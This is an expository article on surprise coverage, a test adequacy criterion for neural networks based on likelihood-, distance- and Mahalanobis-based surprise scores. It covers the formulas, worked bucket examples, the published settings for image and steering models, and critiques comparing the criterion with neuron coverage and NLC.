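# Surprise coverage as a test adequacy criterion for neural networks

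## Test adequacy and the surprise score of a single input

Surprise coverage is a test adequacy criterion for neural networks, a rule for judging how thoroughly a set of test inputs (a test suite) has exercised a trained model. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, along with the score it is based on. The score measures how far the network's internal activity on one input departs from its activity on the training data. To grade a suite, testers divide the range of scores into equal intervals and calculate the share of intervals that contain at least one input's score. Most experiments with surprise coverage date from 2018 to 2023 and used small image classifiers or models that predict a steering angle from a camera image. The general approach comes from software engineering, where testers have long used coverage to help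 decide whether they have tested enough.

### Coverage in programs and in networks

Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so a tester needs a way to judge whether the chosen inputs suffice. An adequacy criterion defines a list of targets, and the tester counts how many of them the test suite reaches. The targets are the program's statements for statement coverage, and the outcomes of each decision, such as the two ways out of an "if", for branch coverage. Both lists are finite and follow directly from the source code, so 100% coverage means that the suite reached every target. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) notes that a European standard for space software, ECSS-E-ST-40C, requires full statement coverage at two critical levels.

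Such a list is useful for a program like the one described in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which misbehaves only when its input equals one particular number. Random inputs will almost never hit that number, but a branch coverage report would show that no test had entered the branch. Coverage reports identify untested code, but even full coverage does not prove a program correct, because a statement can work for the values tried and fail for others.

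This connection between code and behaviour does not hold in a neural network. The code runs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, while the behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set during training. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly picked test inputs executed every line of code in each network, and a single input was enough for most of them.

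Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. A neuron is a unit that computes one output value from the values of the units before it, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test suite. With the threshold at 0.75, the ten random inputs covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any of the fifteen networks, and no more than 1.5% in the three large image classifiers. Neuron coverage also responds to the kind of input. In one small network, two images of the same handwritten digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, compared with about 46 for images of different digits. Neuron coverage is therefore more informative than code coverage, which is full from the start, but having room to rise does not in itself make it a good measure of testing.

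Ma and colleagues refined the count by recording, for each neuron, the range of outputs that it produced on the training data:

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* cuts each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and gives the share of all these sections that the suite reaches.
- *Neuron boundary coverage* counts how often the suite drives neurons out of their training range, with the region below it and the region above it as separate targets for every neuron.
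- *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the neurons that the suite drives above the top of their range.

### The complaint about single inputs

All of these criteria grade a suite by counting neurons, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo objected that such counts give little information about any one input. An image that activates more neurons than another is not clearly the better test, because some inputs naturally activate more neurons. The problem is clearest with the k-multisection criterion. A single input gives each neuron one output, which falls in one of *k* sections, so any input that keeps every neuron within its training range scores exactly 1/*k*. With *k* at 1,000, the value Kim and colleagues used in their experiments, that is 0.1%, whether the image is routine or rare. An input that pushes some neurons outside their ranges scores slightly less, however far outside they go. A tester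 with newly collected images therefore cannot use the criterion to decide which to examine first.

Their longer journal article, *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), adds that an increase in neuron coverage is hard to interpret. A programmer can read a branch and see what it is for, but hardly anyone can say what a given neuron in a large network does.

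They proposed measuring how novel an input is relative to the training data, on the assumption that a model is more prone to error on inputs unlike those it learned from. A good test input, they wrote, should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". (The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) has "overly" instead, which is probably what was meant.) Very familiar inputs are unlikely to reveal anything, since the model should handle them well. Extremely unfamiliar ones may waste effort, because they may never occur in use. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign would surprise an animal classifier, but its developers would learn little from the result. The practical benefit was that each input now had its own score, which *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) singled out as the difference from neuron coverage and the other structural criteria.

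The comparison with the training data uses activation traces. For an input *x* and an ordered set of neurons, the activation trace α(*x*) is the vector of outputs these neurons produce when the network processes *x*. In practice the neurons usually come from a single layer, and the choice of layer can change the results considerably. In 2023, Kim and colleagues used layers of 64 or 128 neurons for four of their image classifiers, so each image's trace contained 64 or 128 numbers. Collecting the training traces takes one pass through the training set, and each new input then takes one run through the network.

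### Three surprise scores

An input's score is called its surprise adequacy (SA), which has three main versions. All three can be computed without knowing the correct output. For a classifier, they normally compare the new trace only with those of training inputs that belong to the predicted class. An image classified as a 4 may be ordinary among digits in general but very odd for a 4.

**Likelihood-based surprise (LSA)** starts from an estimate of how densely the training traces fill the neighbourhood of the new trace. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell-shaped bump on every training trace and averages the bumps. LSA is the negative logarithm of the result:

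$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_H\big(\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training inputs used for the comparison, $K_H$ is the bump and $H$ sets its width. LSA is large when few training traces lie near that of *x*. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so LSA is negative where training traces are packed closely together. Far from the training data, the density is close to zero and LSA can reach the thousands. The range also varies between models, so an LSA of 50 can't be interpreted without knowing the model. When Kim and colleagues set ranges for LSA in 2023, they chose −180 to 2,000 for a classifier of handwritten digits, −5 to 3,200 for a network with 100 classes of images, and −70 to 0 for one of the steering models.

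**Distance-based surprise (DSA)** compares two distances. Let $x_a$ be the training input with the trace nearest to that of *x*, among those that the model puts in the same class as *x*. Let $x_b$ be the training input nearest to $x_a$ among those that the model puts in any other class. Then

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\rVert}$$

DSA is large when the input lies far from its own predicted class relative to the gap between classes in that region. Suppose an image classified as a 4 lies 3 units from the nearest training image of that class, and that training image lies 6 units from the nearest one of another class. The score is 0.5, and it would be 1.5 if the new image lay 9 units away. Because the units cancel, DSA stays of order 1 across models, and Kim and colleagues chose ranges for it with upper ends between 2.0 and 3.2.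 The formula needs classes, so it has no obvious application to a model whose output is a steering angle.

**Mahalanobis-distance surprise (MDSA)** is a later addition, made for reasons of cost. LSA has to compare every new trace with all the stored ones, which becomes slow when the training set is large. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, replaced the stored traces with their mean μ and their covariance matrix *S*, which describes how much the traces vary in each direction:

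$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x) = \sqrt{\big(\alpha(x)-\mu\big)^{\top} S^{-1} \big(\alpha(x)-\mu\big)}$$

MDSA is large when the trace lies far from the mean in directions in which the training traces varied little, because the inverse of the covariance matrix gives those directions more weight. A departure of 3 units counts as 3 in a direction where the training traces have a standard deviation of 1, but as 0.3 where their standard deviation is 10. The 2023 article prints the formula without the inverse, evidently by mistake, since it includes the matrix inversion in its account of the computation required. The article uses MDSA ranges that start at 0 and end between 130 and 6,000.

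*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) observes that MDSA, despite its name, is closer to LSA than to DSA. If the training traces of a class formed a single bell-shaped cloud (a multivariate normal distribution), the negative log density would equal half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, and the two scores would rank inputs identically. But real traces may form several clumps, and a trace in the empty space between them can lie near the mean and get a low MDSA, although LSA would mark it as rare. MDSA is cruder but much faster. In the 2020 study, where every pixel of an image had its own trace, MDSA processed about 55,000 pixels per second and LSA about 250.

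How closely the versions agree depends on the model. Kim and colleagues reported rank correlations in 2023, where 1 means that two scores order the inputs identically and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. LSA and MDSA agreed fairly well on six models, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.94. DSA agreed with both on three of the four classifiers (0.71 to 0.86), but on the classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, its correlation was only 0.10 with LSA and 0.23 with MDSA. A tester using that model can infer almost nothing about an image's LSA from its high DSA. All three versions remain in use, for example in the experiments of *MetaSel* (2025), a method for choosing test inputs for fine-tuned models.

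### Scores and mispredictions

A surprise score is useful to a tester only if it is related to the model's mistakes. In 2018 Kim and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, each with 10,000 test images. They sorted the images by score and measured the model's accuracy on growing sets, starting with the least surprising images and adding more surprising ones. They repeated this starting with the most surprising images and, for comparison, adding images at random. Accuracy fell as they added images with higher scores, and the sets that started with the most surprising images had the lowest accuracy.

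The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence than the MNIST result. The MNIST model was right on 99.31% of the test images, so the trend there depends on about 70 mispredictions, whereas the CIFAR-10 model, at 82.27%, made nearly 1,800. The 2023 article adds a harder dataset, ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 for testing. The network, InceptionV3, was far larger than the earlier ones and had an accuracy of 76.28%, and Kim and colleagues found the same trend. The trend therefore does not seem limited to toy datasets, but it concerns groups of inputs. The accuracy of a growing set is an average over all the inputs in it, so it does not give the probability that the model errs at a particular score.

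The 2020 study gives better evidence about individual inputs, because Kim and colleagues scored the model's output on each image by degree instead of marking it right or wrong. The model, developed at Hyundai, divided road scenes into regions such as lanes, vehicles and road surface, and each score was the overlap between the predicted region and one drawn by a person. Across up to 2,186 test images, the rank correlation between surprise and overlap ranged from about −0.46 to −0.72, depending on the type of region, except in the catch-all category of everything outside the road. There it was about −0.22, and the researchers had expected that category to be noisy. The other correlations are moderate to strong, which still leaves many images out of order but is good enough for some practical purposes. When the researchers left unlabelled the half of the images with the lowest MDSA, fewer than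 5% of those images had an overlap below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings.

Further evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Detection is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of altered from ordinary inputs. In 2018, DSA reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on MNIST, depending on the method of attack, and 0.72 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) independently reproduced part of this in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*. They trained the same MNIST network 100 times and obtained an average AUC of 0.97 for DSA and 0.92 for LSA on adversarial examples. On images with more realistic damage, such as changed contrast, the averages were 0.84 and 0.78. The AUC for LSA on adversarial examples ranged from 0.88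 to 0.96 across training runs that differed only in their random elements.

Such tests provide only indirect evidence about mispredictions. Weiss and colleagues sorted images by whether someone had altered them, regardless of how the model classified them, so an altered image that ranks high counts as a success for the score even if the model classifies it correctly. A high score also does not always mean that a person would find the image difficult. Kim and colleagues found that some synthetic road scenes for one of the steering models scored high despite having little visible distortion, apparently because of a brownish tinge that was rare in the training set.

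Models can also mispredict inputs with low scores. In the 2018 experiments, LSA computed from the deepest hidden layer gave an AUC of only 0.38 for one type of attack on MNIST, which means that the adversarial examples tended to score lower than the ordinary test images. The network's other layers separated the same examples almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99. A tester who used the deepest layer and kept only the most surprising inputs would have discarded many of the images that the model got wrong.

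## How surprise coverage is computed

Surprise coverage (SC) combines the surprise scores of all the inputs in a test suite into one percentage, which shows how much of the range from familiar to surprising the scores cover. A suite of routine images has low SC because its scores cluster at the bottom of the range. SC is also low for a suite of very strange images, whose scores cluster at the top or lie beyond it.

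### The calculation

The tester needs a trained model, its training data and the test suite. The calculation has six steps:

1. Collect the training traces from the chosen layer. For LSA, Kim and colleagues also removed neurons whose outputs hardly vary, because these can make the density estimate fail. In their 2023 model for MNIST, this left 120 of the layer's 128 neurons.
2. Compute the LSA, DSA or MDSA of each test input.
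3. Fix a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* for the scores.
4. Cut the range between them into *n* buckets of equal width.
5. Mark every bucket that contains at least one score. A second score in the same bucket changes nothing.
6. Divide the number of marked buckets by *n*.

Surprise coverage is called LSC, DSC or MDSC, depending on the surprise score used. All classes share one set of buckets, even though testers normally compute a classifier's scores class by class.

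Nearly all the computing time goes into the first two steps. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, LSA and MDSA each took more than four hours, roughly 70% of which was spent running the training images through the network. With a random tenth of the training set, MDSA took about 27 minutes, and its ordering of the test images had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ordering from the full set. A 30% sample raised the correlation to 0.96. These correlations support using a sample to sort inputs more than to measure coverage. If sampling raised every score by a tenth, the order would stay the same, but many inputs would move to a different bucket.

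### The two formulas

In 2018, Kim and colleagues set only an upper bound and started the range at zero. For a suite *X* they defined

$$\mathrm{SC}(X) = \frac{\left|\left\{\, b_i \mid \exists x \in X : \mathrm{SA}(x) \in \left(U\cdot\tfrac{i-1}{n},\; U\cdot\tfrac{i}{n}\right] \right\}\right|}{n}$$

Here $b_i$ is the *i*-th bucket, and the vertical bars give the number of buckets that contain the score of at least one input *x* in the suite. Each bucket excludes its lower end (round bracket) and includes its upper end (square bracket), so a score exactly on a boundary belongs to the lower of the two buckets.

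The 2023 article has a more general version with both bounds:

$$b_i = \left(L + \tfrac{U-L}{n}(i-1),\; L + \tfrac{U-L}{n}\,i\right], \qquad \mathrm{SC}(X) = \frac{\left|\{\, b_i \mid \exists x \in X : \mathrm{SA}(x) \in b_i \}\right|}{n}$$

With *L* = 0, this is the 2018 formula. Kim and colleagues give no reason for the change, but one reason for it is that LSA can fall below zero where training traces are packed closely, and the original formula has no buckets for negative scores. The most familiar inputs, which a good suite should include, would therefore add no coverage. For the steering model whose LSA range runs from −70 to 0, any suite with all its scores in that range would have zero coverage under the original formula. DSA and MDSA cannot be negative, so the 2023 article keeps *L* = 0 for both.

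The first bucket excludes its lower end, so a DSA of 0 falls outside it. A test image gets this score if it is an exact copy of a training image, because the nearest training trace is then identical to its own, at a distance of 0. A suite made up entirely of training images would therefore have a DSC of 0%.

### An example with eight inputs

Suppose a test suite has eight images with DSA scores of 0.15, 0.18, 0.35, 0.52, 0.55, 0.95, 1.32 and 2.45. The tester has chosen *U* = 2 and *n* = 10, so each bucket is 0.2 wide. Dividing a score by 0.2 and rounding up gives its bucket number.

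| DSA score | Score ÷ 0.2 | Bucket | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.18 | 0.90 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 1.75 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.52 | 2.60 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.55 | 2.75 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 5 | 40% |
| 1.32 | 6.60 | 7 | 50% |
| 2.45 | 12.25 | none | 50% |

The suite hits buckets 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, so its coverage is 50%. Two images do not raise coverage because each falls in a bucket that an earlier image had already hit. The last image, the most surprising of the eight, does not raise it either because its score exceeds *U*.

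### Suite size and coverage

Each input has one score, so it can cover at most one bucket. A suite of *m* inputs therefore covers at most min(*m*, *n*)/*n* of the buckets. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 buckets in both studies, so a suite of 100 inputs could cover at most 10% of them, and full coverage would take at least 1,000 inputs. A coverage percentage is hard to interpret without the size of the suite and the number of buckets.

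A single input therefore has a coverage of either 1/*n* or zero. Any two inputs within the criterion's range get the same coverage, so a tester who wants to distinguish them has to go back to their surprise scores. Kim and colleagues criticized k-multisection neuron coverage for the same limitation. Surprise coverage is the coarser of the two when an input is added to an existing suite. With 1,000 buckets and 1,000 sections, it rises by 0.1 percentage points or not at all, whereas k-multisection coverage can rise by much less, because the input may reach a new section in only a few of the network's neurons. The 2023 article describes 0.1 points as the smallest possible step for both criteria, but for k-multisection coverage it is the largest step that one input can cause.

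Adding inputs never lowers surprise coverage as long as the model, the layer, the bounds and *n* stay the same. A marked bucket stays marked, so if suite *Y* contains all of suite *X*, then SC(*X*) ≤ SC(*Y*). Statement and branch coverage share this property, called monotonicity, but it complicates studies that test whether coverage rises with diversity. Coverage can fall if the bounds change. Suppose a tester set *U* to the highest score in the suite each time they computed coverage. The first seven images in the example would cover six of ten buckets. Adding an image with a score of 10 would make each bucket 1 wide and put six of the seven old scores in the first bucket, so coverage would fall from 60% to 30%.

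How fast coverage grows depends on how the scores spread over the buckets. Suppose a tester draws *m* inputs independently from some source, and each has probability $p_i$ of landing in bucket *i*. All *m* inputs miss that bucket with probability $(1-p_i)^m$, so at least one hits it with probability $1-(1-p_i)^m$. Adding these up over the buckets and dividing by *n* gives the expected coverage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SC}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^m\right]$$

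With 1,000 equally likely buckets, 100 inputs cover about 9.5% of the buckets on average, just below the maximum of 10%. A suite of 1,000 inputs covers about 63%, since many land in buckets that others have already hit, and 10,000 inputs cover more than 99.9%.

Expected coverage is highest when inputs are equally likely to fall in each bucket. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 buckets share 99% of the probability equally and the other half share the remaining 1% equally. Then 1,000 inputs cover about 44% of the buckets on average, and 10,000 cover about 59%. The common buckets fill early and further gains depend on rare inputs, so collecting more data of the same kind raises coverage slowly.

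Real scores spread unevenly across the buckets. In 2023, the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test images covered 34.1% of the buckets for LSC, 46.0% for DSC and 53.5% for MDSC. Kim and colleagues measured coverage for four image classifiers, each with at least 10,000 test images, and the ordinary test sets covered between 15.9% and 64.8% of the buckets. Test sets of that size would have covered nearly all the buckets if scores were equally likely to fall in each one.

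The formula assumes independent draws, which suits a random sample of photographs better than frames from a car's camera, because consecutive frames look alike and will tend to have similar scores. A thousand consecutive frames may therefore reach far fewer buckets than a thousand frames from separate trips.

### Two differences from code coverage

In both articles, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that surprise coverage differs from code coverage in two ways. One is that it has no natural finite list of targets, because an input can in theory be arbitrarily surprising. The tester therefore has to set an upper bound on surprise, which Kim and colleagues compare to the way testers handle path coverage.

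The upper bound *U* makes full coverage a finite task by leaving out extreme cases. Path coverage, which counts the complete routes through a program that a test suite exercises, needs a similar limit. A program with a loop that can run any number of times has infinitely many paths, so no suite can cover them all. Testers therefore restrict which paths count, for instance to those that go round each loop at most three times. In both settings, the extreme cases left out are often the least interesting ones.

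The analogy is weaker in other respects. Once a tester limits the loops, the code determines a finite list of paths. The interval from 0 to *U* still contains infinitely many possible scores, so the tester also has to divide it into buckets, and nothing in the network determines where the boundaries should go. In the eight-image example, scores of 0.39 and 0.41 would fall in different buckets, while 0.41 and 0.59 would fall in the same one.

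Raising *U* without changing *n* widens every bucket, whereas raising the limit on loops in path coverage adds longer paths to the list and leaves the old ones in place. If the tester in the example raised *U* from 2 to 4 and kept ten buckets, the score of 0.35 would move into the first bucket with 0.15 and 0.18. To keep the old buckets, the tester would also have to double *n* to 20. The suite would then cover 6 of 20 buckets, since the image with a score of 2.45 would now count, and coverage would drop from 50% to 30%. Similarly, when the loop limit rises in path coverage, the suite covers at least as many paths as before, but usually a smaller share of them.

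An uncovered path is also more informative than an empty bucket. The path is a series of decisions in the code, and a tester can try to construct an input that follows them, or sometimes prove that none exists. An empty bucket gives only an interval of scores, so a tester doesn't know what image would land there and usually can't tell whether a realistic one could.

The other difference concerns removing redundant tests. Teams often want the smallest subset of a suite that keeps its coverage. For code, this is a set-cover problem, which is hard in general because each test covers many targets and their coverage overlaps. Suppose test A covers statements 1 to 4, test B covers 1, 2 and 5, and test C covers 3, 4 and 6. A tester who starts with the largest, A, still needs both others to cover all six statements, although B and C alone would be enough.

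Surprise coverage avoids this difficulty because no input covers two buckets. Keeping one input from each marked bucket gives a set of the smallest possible size with the same coverage. In the eight-image example, such a set has five images, and there are four ways to choose them because buckets 1 and 3 each contain two images.

Reducing a suite this way is easy, but it may not be a good idea. Kim and colleagues note that redundancy has a weaker sense here than in code coverage, where a redundant test runs only statements that other tests also run. Two images in the same bucket may have nothing in common except a similar score. The images that scored 0.52 and 0.55, for example, could be an oddly written 4 and a blurred 7, and discarding either might lose a misprediction that the other does not reveal. Kim and colleagues left a rigorous study of how to optimise suites to future work.

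The same property limits how well surprise coverage can order tests. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* describes two common methods. The coverage-total method sorts inputs by how much each covers on its own, and the coverage-additional method repeatedly picks the input that covers the most new targets. The total method is useless for surprise coverage because every input within the range covers exactly one bucket. The additional method works until it has picked one input for each bucket that the suite can reach. With the MNIST test set and DSC, that would take 460 images. The other 9,540 would then tie at zero and need some other rule to order them.

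Researchers still compare new methods with this ordering. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) proposes a new way of ordering tests and compares it with 23 existing techniques. The comparison includes both rules for the criteria based on neuron coverage, but only the additional rule for the surprise scores, which were first converted into coverage.

### Bounds, buckets and the idea of a criterion

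One reason to put bounds and buckets on a finely graded score comes from a recent dispute over another measure. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, a layer-wise neuron coverage measure that uses no thresholds or sections. For each layer, it measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary over the suite and how strongly they vary together, then adds up the results for all layers. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argued that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion.

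One objection is that NLC can fall when the test suite grows. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two inputs that produce outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. If the pair with +5 and −5 comes first, the value rises from 25 to 62.5, whereas in the other order it stays at 100.

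Kim and colleagues tested the effect of input order on NLC in 2026 by shuffling the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest NLC value was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. For surprise coverage the gap would be zero, because the same scores fall into the same buckets in any order.

The critique's other main objection is that NLC has no maximum. A widely used textbook by Ammann and Offutt defines a coverage criterion as a rule that imposes specific requirements on a set of tests. A measure that can grow forever imposes no such requirements, cannot be expressed as a percentage of targets covered, and gives a team no stopping point for testing. The critique applies the same reasoning to surprise adequacy, whose score is also unbounded. The score becomes a coverage criterion only when the tester sets bounds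 and divides the range between them into buckets, which are then the requirements the suite has to meet.

Two of the five researchers behind the critique, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also devised surprise coverage, so they were assessing a rival to their own measure. However, their claims about growth and order follow directly from the formulas and do not depend on anyone's judgement. The claim that surprise coverage has the advantage of a stopping point is less convincing, because some buckets may contain no realistic input, even though coverage has a maximum of 100%. The 2026 paper acknowledges that full coverage is seldom practical even for ordinary programs and that developers aim for a reasonable level instead. Nobody has established what a reasonable level is for surprise coverage.

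Buckets also have drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues wanted a criterion that describes the continuous outputs of neurons precisely and has no settings to choose by hand, but surprise coverage meets neither requirement. There are also ways to get a figure that never falls without using buckets. For example, the gap between a suite's highest and lowest scores cannot shrink as inputs are added and does not depend on their order, but two extreme inputs can make it large. According to the 2026 critique, a continuous measure, perhaps one based on volume, could have both properties, though it might be hard to compute and harder to interpret than a percentage.

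The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 89 papers published since 2017, lists the surprise coverage criteria LSC, DSC and MDSC as using the training data, producing a percentage and depending on settings that the tester must choose. By the survey's definitions, all three are grey-box criteria, because the tester must be able to read neuron outputs but does not need the network's weights or gradients.

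The survey by Guo and colleagues classifies surprise coverage as a path-wise criterion, meaning one that follows neurons through several connected layers. This label is questionable because surprise scores measure how far an activation trace lies from the training data, without following any path through the network. A trace can include neurons from more than one layer, and in 2018 Kim and colleagues computed some DSA scores from all the neurons in a network, but adding layers only makes the trace a longer list of numbers. Weiss and colleagues describe using a single layer as typical, and the 2026 critique groups surprise coverage with criteria for neurons within layers.

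The survey also shows that the bucket step transfers easily to other scores, since the formula requires only one number per input. DeepLID (2024) replaces the three usual scores with one based on local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in around a given point. It uses gradients to select the important neurons, which makes it a white-box method. A variant, Top-n Surprise Coverage, focuses on the buckets with higher scores. Markov Chain Coverage (2025) buckets a different kind of number. It measures, layer by layer, how far the transition patterns between important neurons differ between the training and test data, and reports the share of buckets that these differences fall into.

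## Choosing the bounds, the number of buckets and the layer

Before computing surprise coverage, a tester must choose the lower bound *L*, the upper bound *U*, the number of buckets *n* and the layer that supplies the activation traces. Kim and colleagues wanted an upper bound to exclude inputs irrelevant to the task, but this aim does not determine its value. Developers can agree that certain images are irrelevant and still not know whether the range of DSA scores should end at 2 or at 5. Kim and colleagues chose the layer, *n* and *U* by hand in 2018, and *n* and both bounds by hand in 2023. Another team could reasonably have chosen different values.

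### The published settings

Four models appear in both studies: the classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two steering models, Dave-2 (designed at Nvidia) and Chauffeur (from a Udacity self-driving challenge). The table gives the ranges that Kim and colleagues chose, and the coverage of each model's ordinary test set before they added any adversarial or synthetic images. Both studies list 1,000 buckets for every model.

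| Model | Criterion | Range, 2018 | Coverage, 2018 | Range, 2023 | Coverage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LSC | 0 to 2,000 | 29.5% | −180 to 2,000 | 34.1% |
| MNIST | DSC | 0 to 2.0 | 46.0% | 0 to 2.0 | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSC | 0 to 100 | 46.2% | −200 to 400 | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | DSC | 0 to 2.0 | 66.2% | 0 to 2.5 | 64.8% |
| Dave-2 | LSC | 0 to 150 | 30.0% | 0 to 80 | 38.8% |
| Chauffeur | LSC | 0 to 5 | 48.9% | −70 to 0 | 47.2% |

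For Dave-2, the upper bound fell from 150 to 80 and coverage rose from 30.0% to 38.8%. One would expect a rise if most images score well below 80, because the same scores are then spread over narrower buckets.

The Chauffeur figures for 2018 and 2023 are close, but they were measured over ranges that do not overlap, so no score could have counted toward coverage in both years. To reach 48.9% in 2018, at least 489 of the 5,614 test images must have scored between 0 and 5. In 2023, at least 472 must have scored between −70 and 0.

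Other things besides the bounds changed between the studies, so the bounds cannot explain all of these differences. The coverage criteria based on single neurons use no surprise bounds, and Kim and colleagues kept their settings the same, but some of their results still changed. For Dave-2, neuron coverage stayed at 79.55%, but k-multisection coverage rose from 33.53% to 36.20%, neuron boundary coverage from 0.51% to 1.79%, and strong neuron activation coverage from 1.03% to 3.53%. Unlike neuron coverage, these three criteria depend on output ranges recorded on the training data. One possible explanation is that the researchers used different training images, or processed them differently, which would also affect LSA. For Chauffeur, even neuron coverage changed, from 22.14% to 27.22%. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers had slightly different accuracies in the two studies, so the researchers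 probably retrained them. For CIFAR-10, they also took the traces from a different layer.

There is also some doubt about the number of buckets used for Dave-2 in 2018. The article reports LSC values of 30% for the ordinary test set and 42%, 42% and 76% for three enlarged sets. With 1,000 buckets, coverage moves in steps of 0.1 points, so four even whole numbers would be a remarkable coincidence. The researchers may have used 50 or 100 buckets for this model. If so, the comparison with 2023 reflects both a change in *U* and a large change in *n*.

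The 2023 article by Kim and colleagues added MDSC and two more classifiers, one for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and one for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes):

| Model | Criterion | Range | Coverage of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LSC | 0 to 2,500 | 43.3% |
| SVHN | DSC | 0 to 3.2 | 48.1% |
| SVHN | MDSC | 0 to 6,000 | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSC | −5 to 3,200 | 15.9% |
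| CIFAR-100 | DSC | 0 to 2.5 | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | MDSC | 0 to 6,000 | 16.4% |
| MNIST | MDSC | 0 to 2,000 | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MDSC | 0 to 2,000 | 31.1% |
| Dave-2 | MDSC | 0 to 150 | 45.2% |
| Chauffeur | MDSC | 0 to 130 | 49.5% |

The CIFAR-100 rows show that a coverage percentage is hard to interpret without its settings. The same 10,000 images, run through the same network, cover 15.9%, 62.6% or 16.4% of the buckets. Kim and colleagues' ranges for LSA and MDSA may extend far beyond the scores of ordinary images, so the two low figures don't show that the test set is poor. Comparing models is just as risky, because the higher LSC on SVHN (43.3%, against 15.9% on CIFAR-100) could reflect better test images, a tighter range or both.

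### Rebucketing the same scores

Changing the settings on a fixed list of scores isolates their effect. The suite of eight images from the earlier example had DSA scores of 0.15, 0.18, 0.35, 0.52, 0.55, 0.95, 1.32 and 2.45, and its coverage was 50% with *U* = 2 and ten buckets. Other settings give very different results:

| *U* | *n* | Bucket width | Buckets hit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
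| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 5 | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 7 | 7% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 40% |

With *U* = 2, seven of the eight scores lie within the range, so the suite can hit at most seven buckets. Once the buckets are narrow enough to separate all seven scores, a larger *n* only adds empty buckets. A single bucket would give 100% coverage to any suite with at least one score in the range.

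In the last row, the image with a score of 2.45 now counts, but coverage is lower than with *U* = 2 and the same number of buckets. The wider buckets group 0.15, 0.18 and 0.35 together, and 0.52, 0.55 and 0.95 together, so these six scores cover two fewer buckets, while the image at 2.45 adds only one.

Doubling *n* cannot raise coverage and can reduce it by at most half. Each bucket splits into two, and a bucket that was hit leaves one or both halves hit. The number of hit buckets therefore at most doubles, while the total always doubles. In the example, going from 10 to 20 buckets halves coverage, because scores that shared a bucket still share one.

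The MNIST test set had a DSC of 46.0% with 1,000 buckets. Using 500 buckets would merge neighbouring buckets in pairs, so the DSC could be anywhere from 46% to 92%, depending on how many marked buckets merged with each other. Doubling *U* while keeping *n* also merges neighbouring buckets in pairs. If no score lies above the old bound, coverage stays the same or falls by up to half. Scores above the old bound can offset part or all of that loss.

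Such changes would matter less if every suite's coverage moved together, because a tester could still use the percentages to choose between suites. But the order can reverse. Suppose suite A has four images with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and suite B has four with scores of 0.1, 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. With five buckets, their coverage depends on *U* as follows:

| *U* | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
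| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |

At *U* = 1, three of suite B's images add no coverage because their scores are above the bound. At *U* = 5, all of suite A's images fall in the first bucket, so differences between scores below 1 do not affect coverage. Both rankings are calculated correctly. The appropriate bound depends on the images the model will receive in use, which the formula does not take into account.

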